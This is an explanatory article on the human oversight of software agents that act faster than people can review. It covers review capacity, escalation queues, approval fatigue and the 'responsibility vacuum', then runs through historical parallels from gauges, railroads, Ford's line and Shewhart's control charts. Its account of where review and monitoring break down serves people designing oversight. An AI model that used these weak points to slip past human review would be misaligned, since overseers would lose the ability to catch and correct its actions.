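# Human oversight of automated agents that act faster than people can review

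## Why review fails when actions come too fast

Human oversight of automated systems is the practice of having people watch what a machine does and approve, correct or stop it. Most of its tools, such as the second signature, the inspection round and the weekly report, come from workplaces where people checked other people's work, so both sides moved at about the same pace. Software agents can act faster than their reviewers. An *agent* is software that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files, issuing refunds or changing server settings, without a person directing each one. Its *action rate* is the number of actions it takes per unit of time. *Review capacity* is the number of actions that the available people can examine and understand in the same time. An organisation can double its action rate in an afternoon by starting more copies of an agent, but it has to hire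 and train people to double its review capacity.

Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that human effort used to limit both the writing and the checking of code, and that reviews, plans and meetings organised this scarce effort. The shared limit kept checking in step with writing. When agents write the code, output grows without extra staff but verification does not, so unchecked changes pile up.

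Suppose twenty agents run day and night, and each takes one action every five seconds. Together they take four actions a second, or 14,400 an hour. A competent reviewer who needs one minute to understand each action can review 60 an hour.

### Approval, review and escalation

Under *prior approval*, a person must approve each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. To keep up with the fleet, an employer needs 240 reviewers working at any moment, twelve for each agent, or 720 people over three eight-hour shifts. This assumes the agents can keep proposing actions while they wait. If an agent can't begin its next action until the last one is approved, each action takes 65 seconds instead of five, even with a reviewer always free, and the fleet slows to about 1,100 actions an hour. Nineteen reviewers could handle that volume, but review time would then limit the fleet's speed.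 The benefit of prior approval is that a person can prevent a harmful action, while other arrangements mostly let a person discover one afterward.

In *after-the-fact review*, actions go ahead without waiting for approval, and people examine all or a sample of them later. Reviewers can find a problem only after the action has happened, so the method suits reversible actions.

*Escalation* passes selected actions or alarms to a person to decide. Often an *automated checker* makes the selection. This is a program or AI model that judges each action and allows or blocks it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this arrangement at the leading AI developers, where staff review a small subset of agent activity, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass. Some safeguards can work without a person in the moment. An *automatic limit* is a fixed bound on actions, enforced by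 machine, such as a maximum refund. A *stop mechanism* halts activity, either automatically when some measure crosses a threshold or on a person's command.

Peer review and status meetings are *informal checks*, safeguards that work only if a person happens to look, notice and object. They look like formal controls because they appear in process documents, and software can refuse any change that lacks a colleague's sign-off. But the software doesn't ensure that the colleague read the change, saw the fault and was willing to say so. Australia's auditing standards board draws a similar distinction in its guidance on company controls (AUASB, 2021). It says that people can bypass, ignore or override manual controls more easily than automated ones, and that automated controls may work better for large numbers of repetitive transactions.

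### Wiener and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a December 1959 lecture that people may act too slowly to control their machines. The journal *Science* printed the lecture the next spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener was responding to the view that people can correct a machine at any time because it can only do what they put into it. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but denied that they will do so in time, since understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. Because people act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", like that of a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

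Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is only part of control. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it until it is too late. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Bottle-making is slow by electronic standards, but the owner is ruined because of the long *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and someone or something noticing it. For machines too fast to interrupt, Wiener advised being quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into them is the one people really want. He offered no measurements, only analogies and the case of checkers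 programs that beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

In *Ironies of Automation*, which draws on process plants and aircraft flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then ask the operator to make sure the automation works. If the designers can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster, weighs more factors and applies the criteria more exactly, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge from a distance whether the decisions look "acceptable", which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If the computer got the job because human judgement was not good enough, it's unclear what judgement the operator should use to accept or reject its decisions.

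People can fail as monitors when too little happens as well as when too much does. In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so the log can look perfect even when the operator has stopped paying attention. She considered slowing the computer to a rate an operator can follow, though this would be less efficient. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

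Bainbridge's argument is strongest for decisions that follow complete rules, and much of what a software agent does isn't fully covered by rules. A reviewer who doesn't know how an agent reached its decision can still recognize an unacceptable action, such as deleting the customer database, but misses mistakes that look plausible. In a later assessment, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge's paper with considerable influence on research into people and machines and finds it relevant to present problems.

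### What a delay costs

*Exposure* is the number of faulty actions a system takes before someone or something stops the fault. It equals the action rate multiplied by the sum of the detection delay and the stopping time. Suppose a bad instruction reaches all twenty agents at a random moment, and every action from then on is wrong. This scenario is plausible. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, guidance written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them.

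Suppose also that the team meets once every 24 hours, and that somebody at the next meeting notices the fault and stops the agents immediately. The fault then lasts between zero and 24 hours, 12 on average, and the agents take an average of 172,800 actions in that time. If a check detects and stops the fault within ten seconds, they take only 40.

Real meetings involve longer waits. *What is a Daily Scrum?*, on the site of the training body Scrum.org, explains that teams using Scrum, a common way of organising software work, meet for 15 minutes every working day. Because nobody meets at the weekend, the average wait for the next meeting rises to about 22 hours, during which the fleet takes some 321,000 actions. With a weekly meeting, the average wait is 84 hours and the fleet takes 1.2 million actions. The team is also unlikely to notice a problem during a daily meeting, because the fleet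 takes 345,600 actions between meetings on consecutive days, or 384 for each second of meeting time.

In *Your process was built for a different speed*, a personal essay without data, Welty writes that when forty changes ship between two meetings, teams summarise them instead, and the meeting continues but no longer governs anything. He says code review still works when the pace changes, because reading a change takes about the same time whether someone spent five minutes or five days writing it. But if each review still takes one minute while the number of actions multiplies, the number of reviewers needed multiplies too, which is why 240 would be needed.

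A reviewer can cut the delay by reading a random sample of actions. One person working round the clock can review one action in 240, so the fleet takes an average of 240 faulty actions before one falls into the sample, whether the fault spoils every action or one in a hundred. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, and someone has to have the authority to stop the agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes three conditions of human control: authority to intervene, independent outside oversight, and enough time to use either while intervention can still change the outcome.

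### Why queues fail suddenly

Escalation looks like a way out. Let an automated checker pass the doubtful actions to a person and wave the rest through. If it escalates one action in a thousand, the fleet generates 14.4 cases an hour, and a single reviewer with a capacity of 60 has time to spare. At four in a thousand there are 57.6 cases an hour, still within capacity. How long a case takes, waiting included, follows from a standard result of queueing theory:

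mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 14.4 cases an hour, this gives 1/45.6 of an hour, or 1.3 minutes, and at 57.6 cases an hour, it gives 1/2.4 of an hour, or 25 minutes.

| Actions escalated | Cases per hour | Reviewer's load | Mean time per case | Fleet actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.4 | 24% | 1.3 minutes | 316 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 28.8 | 48% | 1.9 minutes | 462 |
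| 3 in 1,000 | 43.2 | 72% | 3.6 minutes | 857 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 57.6 | 96% | 25 minutes | 6,000 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 72 | 120% | no stable value | no stable value |

Each row adds the same number of cases. The first two steps together add a couple of minutes to the wait, and the third adds more than twenty. This happens because a reviewer cannot use the idle minutes of a quiet spell on cases that arrive later. A burst of cases therefore leaves a backlog, and a reviewer with 4% of the hour free takes a long time to clear it.

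The formula rests on assumptions. Cases arrive independently and at random around a steady average. Review times vary in the pattern that statisticians call exponential, with many short reviews and a few long ones. There is one reviewer, who neither tires nor hurries, and the queue has run long enough to settle. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version that shows how much the second assumption matters:

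mean wait before review = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). For the exponential pattern c² is 1, which gives 24 minutes of waiting at 96% load, plus the minute of review. If every review took exactly one minute, c² would be 0 and the total would be 13 minutes. Regular review times shorten the wait, but they don't change the factor load / (1 − load), which makes the curve steep. Bursts of arrivals lengthen the wait, and a fault that hits twenty agents at once is likely to produce a burst.

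When cases arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, the mean wait has no finite value, but the backlog builds gradually. At 72 cases an hour it grows by about 12 an hour, so after an eight-hour day the reviewer is roughly 96 cases behind. Adding reviewers raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for governing agents, models several people sharing one queue and finds that the wait still diverges at full load. Under its practical test, escalation is useless if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. A 25-minute wait may be fine for a refund but too long for an email. If a class of action fails the test, the designer can add reviewers, escalate less, block that class outright, or refuse by default.

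*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if an institution caps its total review time while demand grows at a compound rate, it can keep its backlog bounded only if the share of cases it admits to review shrinks towards zero at the same rate. One reviewer covers one in 240 of the present fleet's actions, and would cover one in 480 if the fleet grew to forty agents.

### Authority without understanding

This assumes that the reviewer spends a full minute on each case even as the queue grows. A reviewer under pressure can instead keep the queue short by reading less. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens then in a software pipeline where agents write changes, automated tests run on each change (continuous integration), and a person signs off before release. The paper uses G for the number of decisions per hour that need approval and H for the number that a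 person can understand and verify.

A person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises their formal right to make it. They have *capacity* if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision does, what it rests on and how it could go wrong. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when an irreversible decision has gone through and nobody had both authority and capacity. While G, the rate at which agents produce decisions, stays at or below H, the rate at which people can review them, the reviewer has both. When G is far above H, the reviewer keeps the authority but loses the capacity, even though nobody has broken a rule. The approval record looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change or glanced at a green tick. After an accident, the reviewer points to the tests, which trace back to the agent's own report that it had finished, and investigators find nobody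 who both approved the change and understood it.

Romanchuk and Bondar present a conceptual model with schematic examples and no data, and they say the argument needs no empirical calibration. They are right about the modest version of their claim. If output can grow without limit, each decision requires its own human signature, no one owns the batch as a whole and the organisation prefers throughput, then at some rate the signatures must lose their meaning. With one reviewer, the fleet's output is 240 times what that person can review, and no experiment is needed to show that the reviewer does not understand what he or she signs.

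Romanchuk and Bondar also make the stronger claim that past a certain multiple of H (the reviewer's capacity), which they call τ, verification undergoes "a phase transition in the decision regime" and stops working altogether, because the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it. That follows if every decision needs the same minimum time and the reviewer divides time equally among them. But a reviewer who can handle 60 cases an hour and receives 120 could either give each one 30 seconds and perhaps understand none, or read 60 properly and pass the other 60 unread. With the second approach, a quarter of cases would still get a real review at 240 an hour. The share understood is H divided by G (the rate at which cases arrive), so it falls gradually as G rises. In their introduction, Romanchuk and Bondar themselves describe verification as degrading as G passes H, before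 it ceases to function, which fits poorly with a sudden transition.

In other models, the decline can start earlier. In the one by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer weighs the chance of catching an error against the delay that each extra minute of checking adds for every draft in line. The best policy is to check only drafts whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold, and to spend more time on riskier ones. As congestion grows, the threshold gradually rises and the time per draft shrinks. In their worked example, risky drafts become more common, the team's load rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers who are idle more than a third of the time therefore rationally pass, unchecked, drafts that they think have a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the model is even roughly right, keeping G below H does not guarantee careful review.

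*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates approval fatigue, the decline in attention that makes people approve requests without reading them. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until only 20% remains. The decline takes 40 cases, or 40 minutes at one case a minute. It depends on the total number of cases reviewed, so a slow stream of requests without a break would also wear the reviewer down.

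Turan assumed the shape of that curve, and Bartolucci and Vivo assumed how their reviewer weighs costs, so neither model refutes the cliff. They do show that overload need not produce one. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations track how long people spend on each approval, how often they overrule the machine, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. Plotting those figures against workload would show whether review fails suddenly or declines gradually. A team can locate a sudden drop and keep its workload below that point, but in a gradual decline no particular day stands out as the one when review stopped working.

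Romanchuk and Bondar's most provocative claim is that adding automated tests, the usual response to a bad release, leads reviewers to inspect the code less. They argue that a test result is far quicker to read than the code, and a reviewer with fixed time will drift towards whatever is quickest. Over time reviewers also lose the habit of reading the code, and H itself shrinks. The mechanism is plausible, but whether it does harm depends on how much the tests reduce risk, which they leave out. If the tests catch faults, the changes that pass are safer, and a reviewer should spend less time on them. The harm comes when passing tests lower the reviewer's suspicion by more than they lower the risk, for example because they never exercise the faulty code. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that tests correctly validate what they cover. Their complaint is about lost understanding, which could happen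 even while a team's defect rate improves.

They see three options, each with a drawback. An organisation can limit output to what people can verify. With a single reviewer, each of the twenty agents could then act only once every 20 minutes instead of every five seconds. It can make someone answerable for a whole batch or system, and that person then accepts the risk of 345,600 actions a day without having seen most of them. Or it can grant the machines authority to act and accept liability as an organisation, though they note that the law on this is largely undeveloped. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), writing about automated science, predicts that nobody will be able to slow the agents down, which rules out the first option. It proposes control through machine checks, review by other agents with an audited error rate, and people who set the goals and can stop a run. It also calls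 for enough people who still understand the field to audit a sample of the results and recognise an error that all the agents share.

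## From the craft workshop to the assembly line

In a craft workshop, people could hardly produce work faster than they reviewed it, because the person who made a thing also inspected it. Henry Ford's memoir *My Life and Work* (1922) describes an old man who made axe handles by hand. He cut each one from seasoned hickory, fitted the curve to the hand and the grain of the wood, then weighed and balanced it. Working from dawn until dark, he finished about eight a week, or one every three-quarters of a day over a six-day week, and sold all but those whose balance was off. Ford told the story to show how wasteful hand work was. But the old man could catch a mistake very soon after making it, and a slip of the chisel spoiled only one handle.

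A master craftsman could extend this arrangement to a few other people in the same room. He saw their work as they did it, and they learned what counted as good enough by working beside him for years. Customers who couldn't judge the goods relied on his reputation. Long-distance trade also depended on personal trust. The communications scholar James Beniger argues in *The Control Revolution* (1986, excerpted at length in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*) that colonial American merchants preferred to deal with relatives because they couldn't follow distant transactions closely or count on the law to enforce them.

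A master can oversee only as many people as he can watch in person. A second workshop needs a second master, who takes years to train and whose standard will differ slightly from the first's, so a part from one shop may not fit a product from the other. This was a serious problem for an army with thousands of broken guns to repair, though it mattered little to people who owned axes.

### Gauges at Harpers Ferry

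The War of 1812 exposed what American Rifleman calls the US Army's logistical chaos. In 1815 the Ordnance Department, which bought and made the Army's weapons, began pushing the federal armouries at Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia, towards uniformity. It sent private makers pattern weapons, perfect specimens to copy, and it introduced precision gauges. Someone copying a pattern has to judge how close is close enough, whereas a gauge sets the limits in advance. A later type, the "go/no-go" gauge, checks a hole with a plug that has one end at the smallest permitted size and the other at the largest. If the hole is good, the small end goes in and the large end doesn't. The inspector doesn't need to be a gunsmith, and any two inspectors should reach the same verdict.

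John Hall, a New England gunmaker, tried to build a whole weapon this way. In 1817 he made 100 of his rifles by hand for the Army. According to the National Park Service's *John H Hall*, he signed a contract in 1819 to make 1,000 more at Harpers Ferry, and set out to give them interchangeable parts. He then spent nearly five years on tools and machinery, and the National Firearms Museum dates the first assembled rifles to 1824 or later. Much of the skill was built into the machines. The American Precision Museum's *John H. Hall* describes milling machines whose guides and stops kept the work to the right shape so well that boys could operate them. In 1832 Colonel George Talcott of the Ordnance Department judged that no other factory made parts as uniform as Hall's, and that machines did almost all the work.

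Gauges remained in use after Hall's project ended. Google Arts & Culture displays the set that an Army inspector, Major William Anderson Thornton, used to measure each part of the Harpers Ferry rifle of 1841. An inspector with such a set only has to test whether a part fits, because the difficult judgement of how much error a working rifle can tolerate has already been made once for all the rifles.

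### The collision on the Western Railroad

A train doesn't wait for an inspector the way a rifle part on a bench does. On October 5, 1841, the day after the Western Railroad completed its line from Worcester, Massachusetts, to the New York border, two passenger trains collided at full speed on a single track at Chester. George Bliss reports in *Historical Memoir of the Western Railroad* (1863) that the eastbound train was fifty minutes late at Chester village, where the company's printed rules required it to wait for the westbound one. Its conductor, Warren, kept going. He and a child died, and other passengers had broken limbs and other injuries.

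The chief engineer had tried to add a second safeguard that day. He wrote an order telling Warren that if his train was delayed, he should wait an hour at Pittsfield and stay an hour behind schedule from there on. He gave the order to Lee, the conductor of the westbound morning train, but Lee didn't hand it over when he met Warren at Pittsfield.

Beniger writes that early railroads lacked timetables, standard signals and synchronised watches, among other things. By Bliss's account, though, the Western already had printed rules, but they worked only if Warren obeyed them, just as the written order worked only if Lee remembered it. Bliss was the company's general agent in 1841 and later its president, so it suited him to blame two conductors. But a committee of the state legislature accepted that the directors were not at fault.

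No manager could have stepped in, because in 1841 an order on the Western travelled no faster than a train. The telegraph spread across the United States only after Samuel Morse demonstrated it between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. Early trains ran at up to thirty miles an hour, according to Beniger, and two trains approaching each other at that speed would cover the last mile between them in a minute.

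The company responded by making the conductor's decisions in advance. Beniger writes that each conductor on the reorganised Western carried a synchronised watch, a precise timetable and detailed instructions for delays and breakdowns. He thinks these conductors may have been the first people to serve as "programmable, distributed decision makers". Two conductors who cannot communicate can each work out where the other must be waiting, as long as both have the same timetable, time and rules.

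They also both have to follow the rules. On August 12, 1853, a conductor on the Providence and Worcester Railroad entered a single-track section at Valley Falls, Rhode Island, with four minutes to spare when the timetable required five. Fourteen people died in the collision. In an earlier accident, in December 1840, a train of empty cars on the Western Railroad ran away down an icy slope at Springfield and killed four employees. Investigators found too few brakes on the freight cars, and the company put brakes on all of them. People still had to apply the brakes, but nobody had to remember a rule for the brakes to be there.

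Railroads used written rules and watches to set what each train should do, but head office also had to know what was happening along hundreds of miles of track. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum divided the Erie Railroad into geographical divisions, each under a superintendent who sent detailed reports to headquarters. He also drew up what may have been the first organisation chart in American business. In *The Railroads*, the business historian Alfred Chandler traces the basic structure of the modern American corporation to arrangements like these.

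### Ford's line at Highland Park

Ford built much of this control into the factory itself. Around April 1, 1913, his plant at Highland Park, near Detroit, began assembling flywheel magnetos, which generated the current for the engine's spark, on a moving line. *My Life and Work* says that one man had taken about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto, and that splitting the job into 29 operations cut this to 13 minutes and 10 seconds of labour. But it also says that the lone worker had made 35 to 40 in a nine-hour day, which is roughly 14 or 15 minutes each. If the daily output is right, splitting the job saved very little. The large savings came when managers raised the line by eight inches, which cut the time to seven minutes, and then adjusted its speed, which cut it to five. They tried sixty inches a minute, which was too fast, and eighteen, which was too slow, before settling on forty-four.

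Chassis assembly followed. The best average with the chassis standing still had been 12 hours and 28 minutes. In a trial, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis along the floor while six assemblers walked beside it, which cut the time to 5 hours and 50 minutes. In early 1914, a waist-high line and narrower tasks reduced it to 1 hour and 33 minutes.

Those 93 minutes are the total labour time of everyone who worked on one chassis. The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), an article by a museum curator, mistakes them for the interval between finished cars. The same museum's catalogue entry, *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*, records that by April 1914 three parallel lines could make more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours. That is one every 72 seconds on each line.

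At this rate a foreman could not examine each man's work as a master had done. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, much of the checking took place before assembly, with go/no-go gauges for every part. Dividing the work into small tasks also reduced the need for checking. One man put in a bolt, another put on the nut and a third tightened it, so each had few ways to make a mistake. The line set the pace, and Ford (2013), the company's centenary account, says that engineers used it to slow down fast workers and speed up slow ones.

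Separate inspectors took over checks that workers had once done themselves. The bench where men joined pistons to their connecting rods originally had no inspector, and many assemblies came back from the engine line as defective. *My Life and Work* gives the output of its 28 men as 175 a day, but the stated time of three minutes per assembly implies that each man made about that many. A foreman with a stopwatch found that the men spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He split the job into three, put three men on each side of a bench and placed an inspector at the end. These seven people made 2,600 assemblies in eight hours. Counting the inspector, that was about 2.4 times the previous hourly output per person, if each man had made 175 a day.

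That inspector saw a new assembly every 11 seconds. He could plausibly keep up because the job consisted of a pin, some oil and two screws, and he knew in advance what might be wrong. Ford did not leave such checks to colleagues because he thought too much good fellowship could lead one man to cover up another's faults.

A 1915 list of the chassis line's 45 stations, reprinted in Assembly's *How to Assemble a Model T*, puts one man at station 43 as final inspector, to tag defects. Suppose a worker at the first station began fitting faulty brackets and nobody noticed before station 43. With one chassis at each station, the first bad one would reach the inspector after about 50 minutes, with some forty more behind it, whereas the old man had risked only one axe handle at a time.

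### Beniger's crisis of control

Beniger argues that such changes belong to a single story. Before steam, people had to control an economy that moved at the speed of wind, water and animals, "rarely more than a few miles per hour" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Steam moved goods and materials too fast for people to control unaided. The resulting "crisis of control" began on the railroads and spread to factories, distribution and sales. Businesses responded with bureaucracy and with information technology such as the telegraph, the typewriter and the punched card. Better control then allowed higher speeds, which required still more control.

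Beniger's definition of rationalization explains why the answer worked. He describes this reduction of particular cases to standard ones as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". With Thornton's gauges, an inspector could ignore everything a gunsmith might notice about a rifle part except whether it fitted, and so could check it quickly.

In an admiring 1995 review of Beniger's book, also titled *The Control Revolution*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that Beniger neglects the military and hardly looks beyond the United States. The neglect of the military matters here because the armouries fit Beniger's thesis badly. Hall designed his machines before he had produced a single rifle at Harpers Ferry, so he can hardly have been responding to production that was too fast to inspect. The Army wanted uniform parts because of its supply troubles,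 and it paid for years of tooling that a private gunmaker would have struggled to afford.

American railroads were slow to reform despite the danger. Benjamin Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System?*, finds that collisions remained common after the Civil War and that many managers resisted public calls for change, arguing that American methods were cheaper and more flexible. On one main Massachusetts line, a stationmaster held up fingers to show a passing engine driver how many minutes ahead the previous train was.

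Other historians dispute the motive. Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers broke up skilled work to cheapen it and to move knowledge of the job from workers to managers. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) made a related argument about machine tools after the Second World War. One method of automating them recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. Another, numerical control, ran the tool from a program that engineers could write in an office. Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because it took decisions off the shop floor. If he is right, speed can't be the whole explanation, since playback also automated the work.

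Highland Park offers evidence for both sides. Ford said that he could not find enough machinists, and that training as many skilled men as he needed would have taken more than a hundred years. That is a problem of scale, much as Beniger describes. But at the piston bench, the foreman took control of the men's movements before the work sped up. Ford also boasted that his factories had almost no titles, records or meetings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry responded to speed with bureaucracy. He could do without much of the paperwork because the line set each man's next task and how long he had to do it. Beniger's account is most convincing for the railroads, where trains moved faster than any message a manager could send. In the factory, the desire to direct labour is hard to separate from the desire for speed, because managers used each to achieve the other.

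### What the changes cost

A gauge detects only the faults that its designer thought to measure. A part of the right size can still be made of brittle steel, which a gunsmith might have felt while filing it by hand. If the design is bad, uniform parts give every rifle the same fault. Factories later adopted statistical sampling, which made measurement cheaper but still missed the faults that nobody had thought to measure.

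Railroad conductors lost the freedom to act on what they could see. Scientific American's *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals* describes a westbound Erie train waiting at Turner's, New York, for another that could not arrive for five or six hours. Charles Minot, the line's superintendent, was aboard and telegraphed the agent at Port Jervis to hold all eastbound trains so that his own could safely go ahead. Before the telegraph, the rule that kept trains apart made such waits unavoidable. The telegraph gave the company back some flexibility, but whoever sent the orders now made the decision, and the conductor still had to obey.

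Most jobs at Ford came to require little skill. About 5% of the men in the foundry were thoroughly skilled moulders and core setters, and the other 95% each did one operation that, by Ford's account, anyone could learn within two days. Henry Ford answered critics by saying that the skill had moved into planning and toolmaking, and his toolmakers were indeed highly skilled. But he also counted "the reduction of the necessity for thought on the part of the worker" among the results of his methods. A worker who knew only one operation was poorly placed to notice that something was wrong with the car, and workers gained the power to stop the line for such a fault only in later factories. Even an attentive final inspector could miss faults. The radiator was filled with water at station 44, one step after he had looked at the chassis, so a leak would show only once the car had passed him.

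## Control charts, sampling and the stop cord in factories

Early twentieth-century factories usually inspected finished goods piece by piece, as Ford's inspectors did. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, employed more than 5,000 people in the inspection department of its Hawthorne Works near Chicago, according to Assembly Magazine. But people who check huge numbers of similar pieces tend to grow careless, so faulty goods still got out. Quality Digest recounts that when this happened, senior managers commonly asked the chief inspector why he had let the goods through, and less often asked the production manager why he had made them that way.

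In the 1920s, engineers in the Bell System worked out how much a factory could learn from a sample. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, so inspectors learn about as much from checking two hundred pieces in a batch of a million as in a batch of ten thousand. A factory can therefore increase output without a proportional increase in review capacity, if it accepts a calculable risk of misjudging a batch.

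### Shewhart's control chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist, joined Western Electric in 1918. His supervisor, George Edwards, mentioned how difficult it was to design a good inspection report. In a memo that NIST, the US standards institute, dates to May 16, 1924, Shewhart described such a report as one that would "give at a glance the greatest amount of accurate information". He attached a chart that showed whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memo.

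The percentage of faulty pieces varies even when nothing in the factory has changed. A manager who responds to every rise will adjust machines that were working properly, which makes the output more variable. Shewhart therefore distinguished *chance variation*, the combined effect of many small influences that are always present, from *assignable causes*, which people can find and remove, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of wire.

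His chart needs an estimate of how far chance alone can move the fault rate. Suppose each item is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. Score a faulty item 1 and a good one 0. The average score is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of faults among n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard deviation is the square root of that, and Shewhart drew his limits three standard deviations from the normal rate:

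limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Wheeler (2024) notes in *A History of the Chart for Individual Values* that statisticians would now call the 1924 chart a p-chart, after this p.

With a normal fault rate of 2% and samples of 200, the standard deviation is 0.99 percentage points and the upper limit is 4.97%. Ten faults in a sample (5%) is the smallest number above the limit, so ten or more are the signal to look for a cause. The lower limit is below zero and has no use here.

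If the rate is still 2%, one sample in 134 will have ten or more faults by chance. For measurements that follow the bell curve, three-sigma limits give a false alarm about once in 370 samples. Counts of rare faults have a longer tail above the average than below it, so high counts are more common than the bell curve predicts.

If the fault rate rises to 5%, each sample has a 55% chance of containing ten or more faults. The chart then signals after 1.8 samples on average, and within three samples 91% of the time. It detects smaller changes much more slowly. After a rise to 3%, each sample has only an 8% chance of crossing the limit, and the average wait is twelve samples.

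Narrower limits would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms. Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations based on experience at Western Electric, where frequent false alarms led operators to ignore the chart. Western Electric's 1956 handbook added rules for spotting suspicious runs of points inside the limits. Champ and Woodall calculated in 1987 that the handbook's full set of four rules produces a false alarm about every 90 samples, instead of every 370 with the limits alone. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced an alternative, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far each sample exceeds an allowance, so several slightly bad samples in a row can trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone.

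A p-chart can also be used to monitor the twenty agents introduced earlier, which together take 14,400 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends a minute on each action needs three hours and twenty minutes to check a sample of 200. If the fault rate rises from 2% to 5% as a sample begins, the chart takes about six hours on average to signal. By then the agents have taken about 88,000 actions, 4,400 of them faulty. This is far better than waiting for the next daily meeting, and the chart gives a false alarm only about once every 19 days. But it only detects change, so a steady fault rate of 2%, or 288 faulty actions an hour, counts as normal.

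Histories disagree about how quickly the chart caught on. Some describe its adoption at Western Electric as a success from early on, but Managers-Net reports that for many years it "did not take at all" at Hawthorne, where people found sampling inspection more practical. The chart spread widely during the Second World War, when the War Department first recommended that its suppliers use statistical methods and then required it.

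### Acceptance sampling

Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, developed the sampling inspection that Hawthorne preferred. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) addresses a buyer who must decide whether to accept a finished batch. The buyer tests a random sample and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults. Dodge and Romig wrote that this places "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the lowest inspection cost.

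Suppose that a batch with 2% faulty items is satisfactory and one with 5% is not. The buyer can make two kinds of error. Rejecting a good batch is the *producer's risk*, because the producer bears the loss, and accepting a bad one is the *consumer's risk*.

| Sample size | Most faults allowed | Good batch (2%) rejected | Bad batch (5%) accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 21% | 6% |
| 200 | 7 | 5% | 21% |
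| 200 | 9 | 0.7% | 45% |
| 400 | 12 | 6% | 4% |

With 200 items, a stricter limit only moves the risk from the buyer to the producer. A larger sample can make both risks small.

Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objects to the common practice of fixing the two risks without regard to batch size. A 4% chance of wrongly accepting a batch matters more when the batch is a day's output of the fleet, 345,600 actions, than when it is a hundred relays. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains ready-made plans that Western Electric had already used for about fifteen years. In double sampling, the inspector takes a small first sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive, which saves work on batches that are clearly good or bad.

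Acceptance sampling suits work that someone can hold back until an inspector has checked it, such as a batch of relays, a draft letter or unshipped code. It works less well for an agent's refunds, which have already gone out by the time anyone samples them, so rejecting the batch means trying to get the money back.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the release rule in advance. Agents answer a set of pilot tasks, and an automated verifier selects the answers good enough to release without human review. Experts then grade the answers that would have been released under stricter and looser versions of the rule. The organisation picks the version that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below a limit α. The chance of picking a version that exceeds this limit is at most δ, which is the consumer's risk in Dodge and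 Romig's terms. The guarantee covers tasks that resemble the pilot tasks, so it may no longer hold when customers start asking for something new.

### What a clean sample proves

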